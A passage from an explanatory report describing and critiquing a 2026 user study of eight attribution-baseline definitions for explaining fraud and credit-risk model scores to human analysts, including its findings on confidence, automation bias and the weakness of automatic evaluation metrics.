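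Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, ran a larger study that did compare definitions. They tested eight: a reference point of all zeros, a reference point of average values, uniform draws, whole rows of background data (the interventional version), shuffled columns, a conditional version, and two that compare a case with others chosen for their predictions. For each definition, they trained a network to produce the attributions in one pass, so that differences in software wouldn't be mistaken for differences in definition. Thirty-seven people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five data sets on risks such as fraud and credit default. The reviewers saw the model's score, either alone or with one of the eight explanations, without knowing which definition it used. They decided whether the case was risky and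 rated their confidence and the explanation's clarity.

None of the eight definitions made the analysts more accurate than they were without an explanation, but the explanations did make them more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could encourage automation bias, in which people trust a system's output more than its accuracy justifies.

The study also tested whether the usual automatic scores predict what people find helpful. These scores had little connection with how clear the analysts found an explanation or how confident they felt. On the deletion test, where lower is better, the all-zeros reference did best, with 0.11 against 0.19 for the reference of average values. The standard errors were 0.08 and 0.13, so that difference is uncertain.

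The study is weaker evidence on conditional values than its size suggests. The researchers estimated these values roughly, by giving more weight to background cases that resemble the one under review, and left out causal and on-manifold versions as too slow for live fraud checks. If the reviews were split equally among the eight definitions and a condition without explanations, each would get about 415, spread over five data sets and two types of model, so small differences in accuracy between definitions could easily go unnoticed. The analysts' task was to spot risky cases rather than work out how the model behaves. An explanation could describe the model perfectly and still not help them if the model's score already gave them most of the information they could use.
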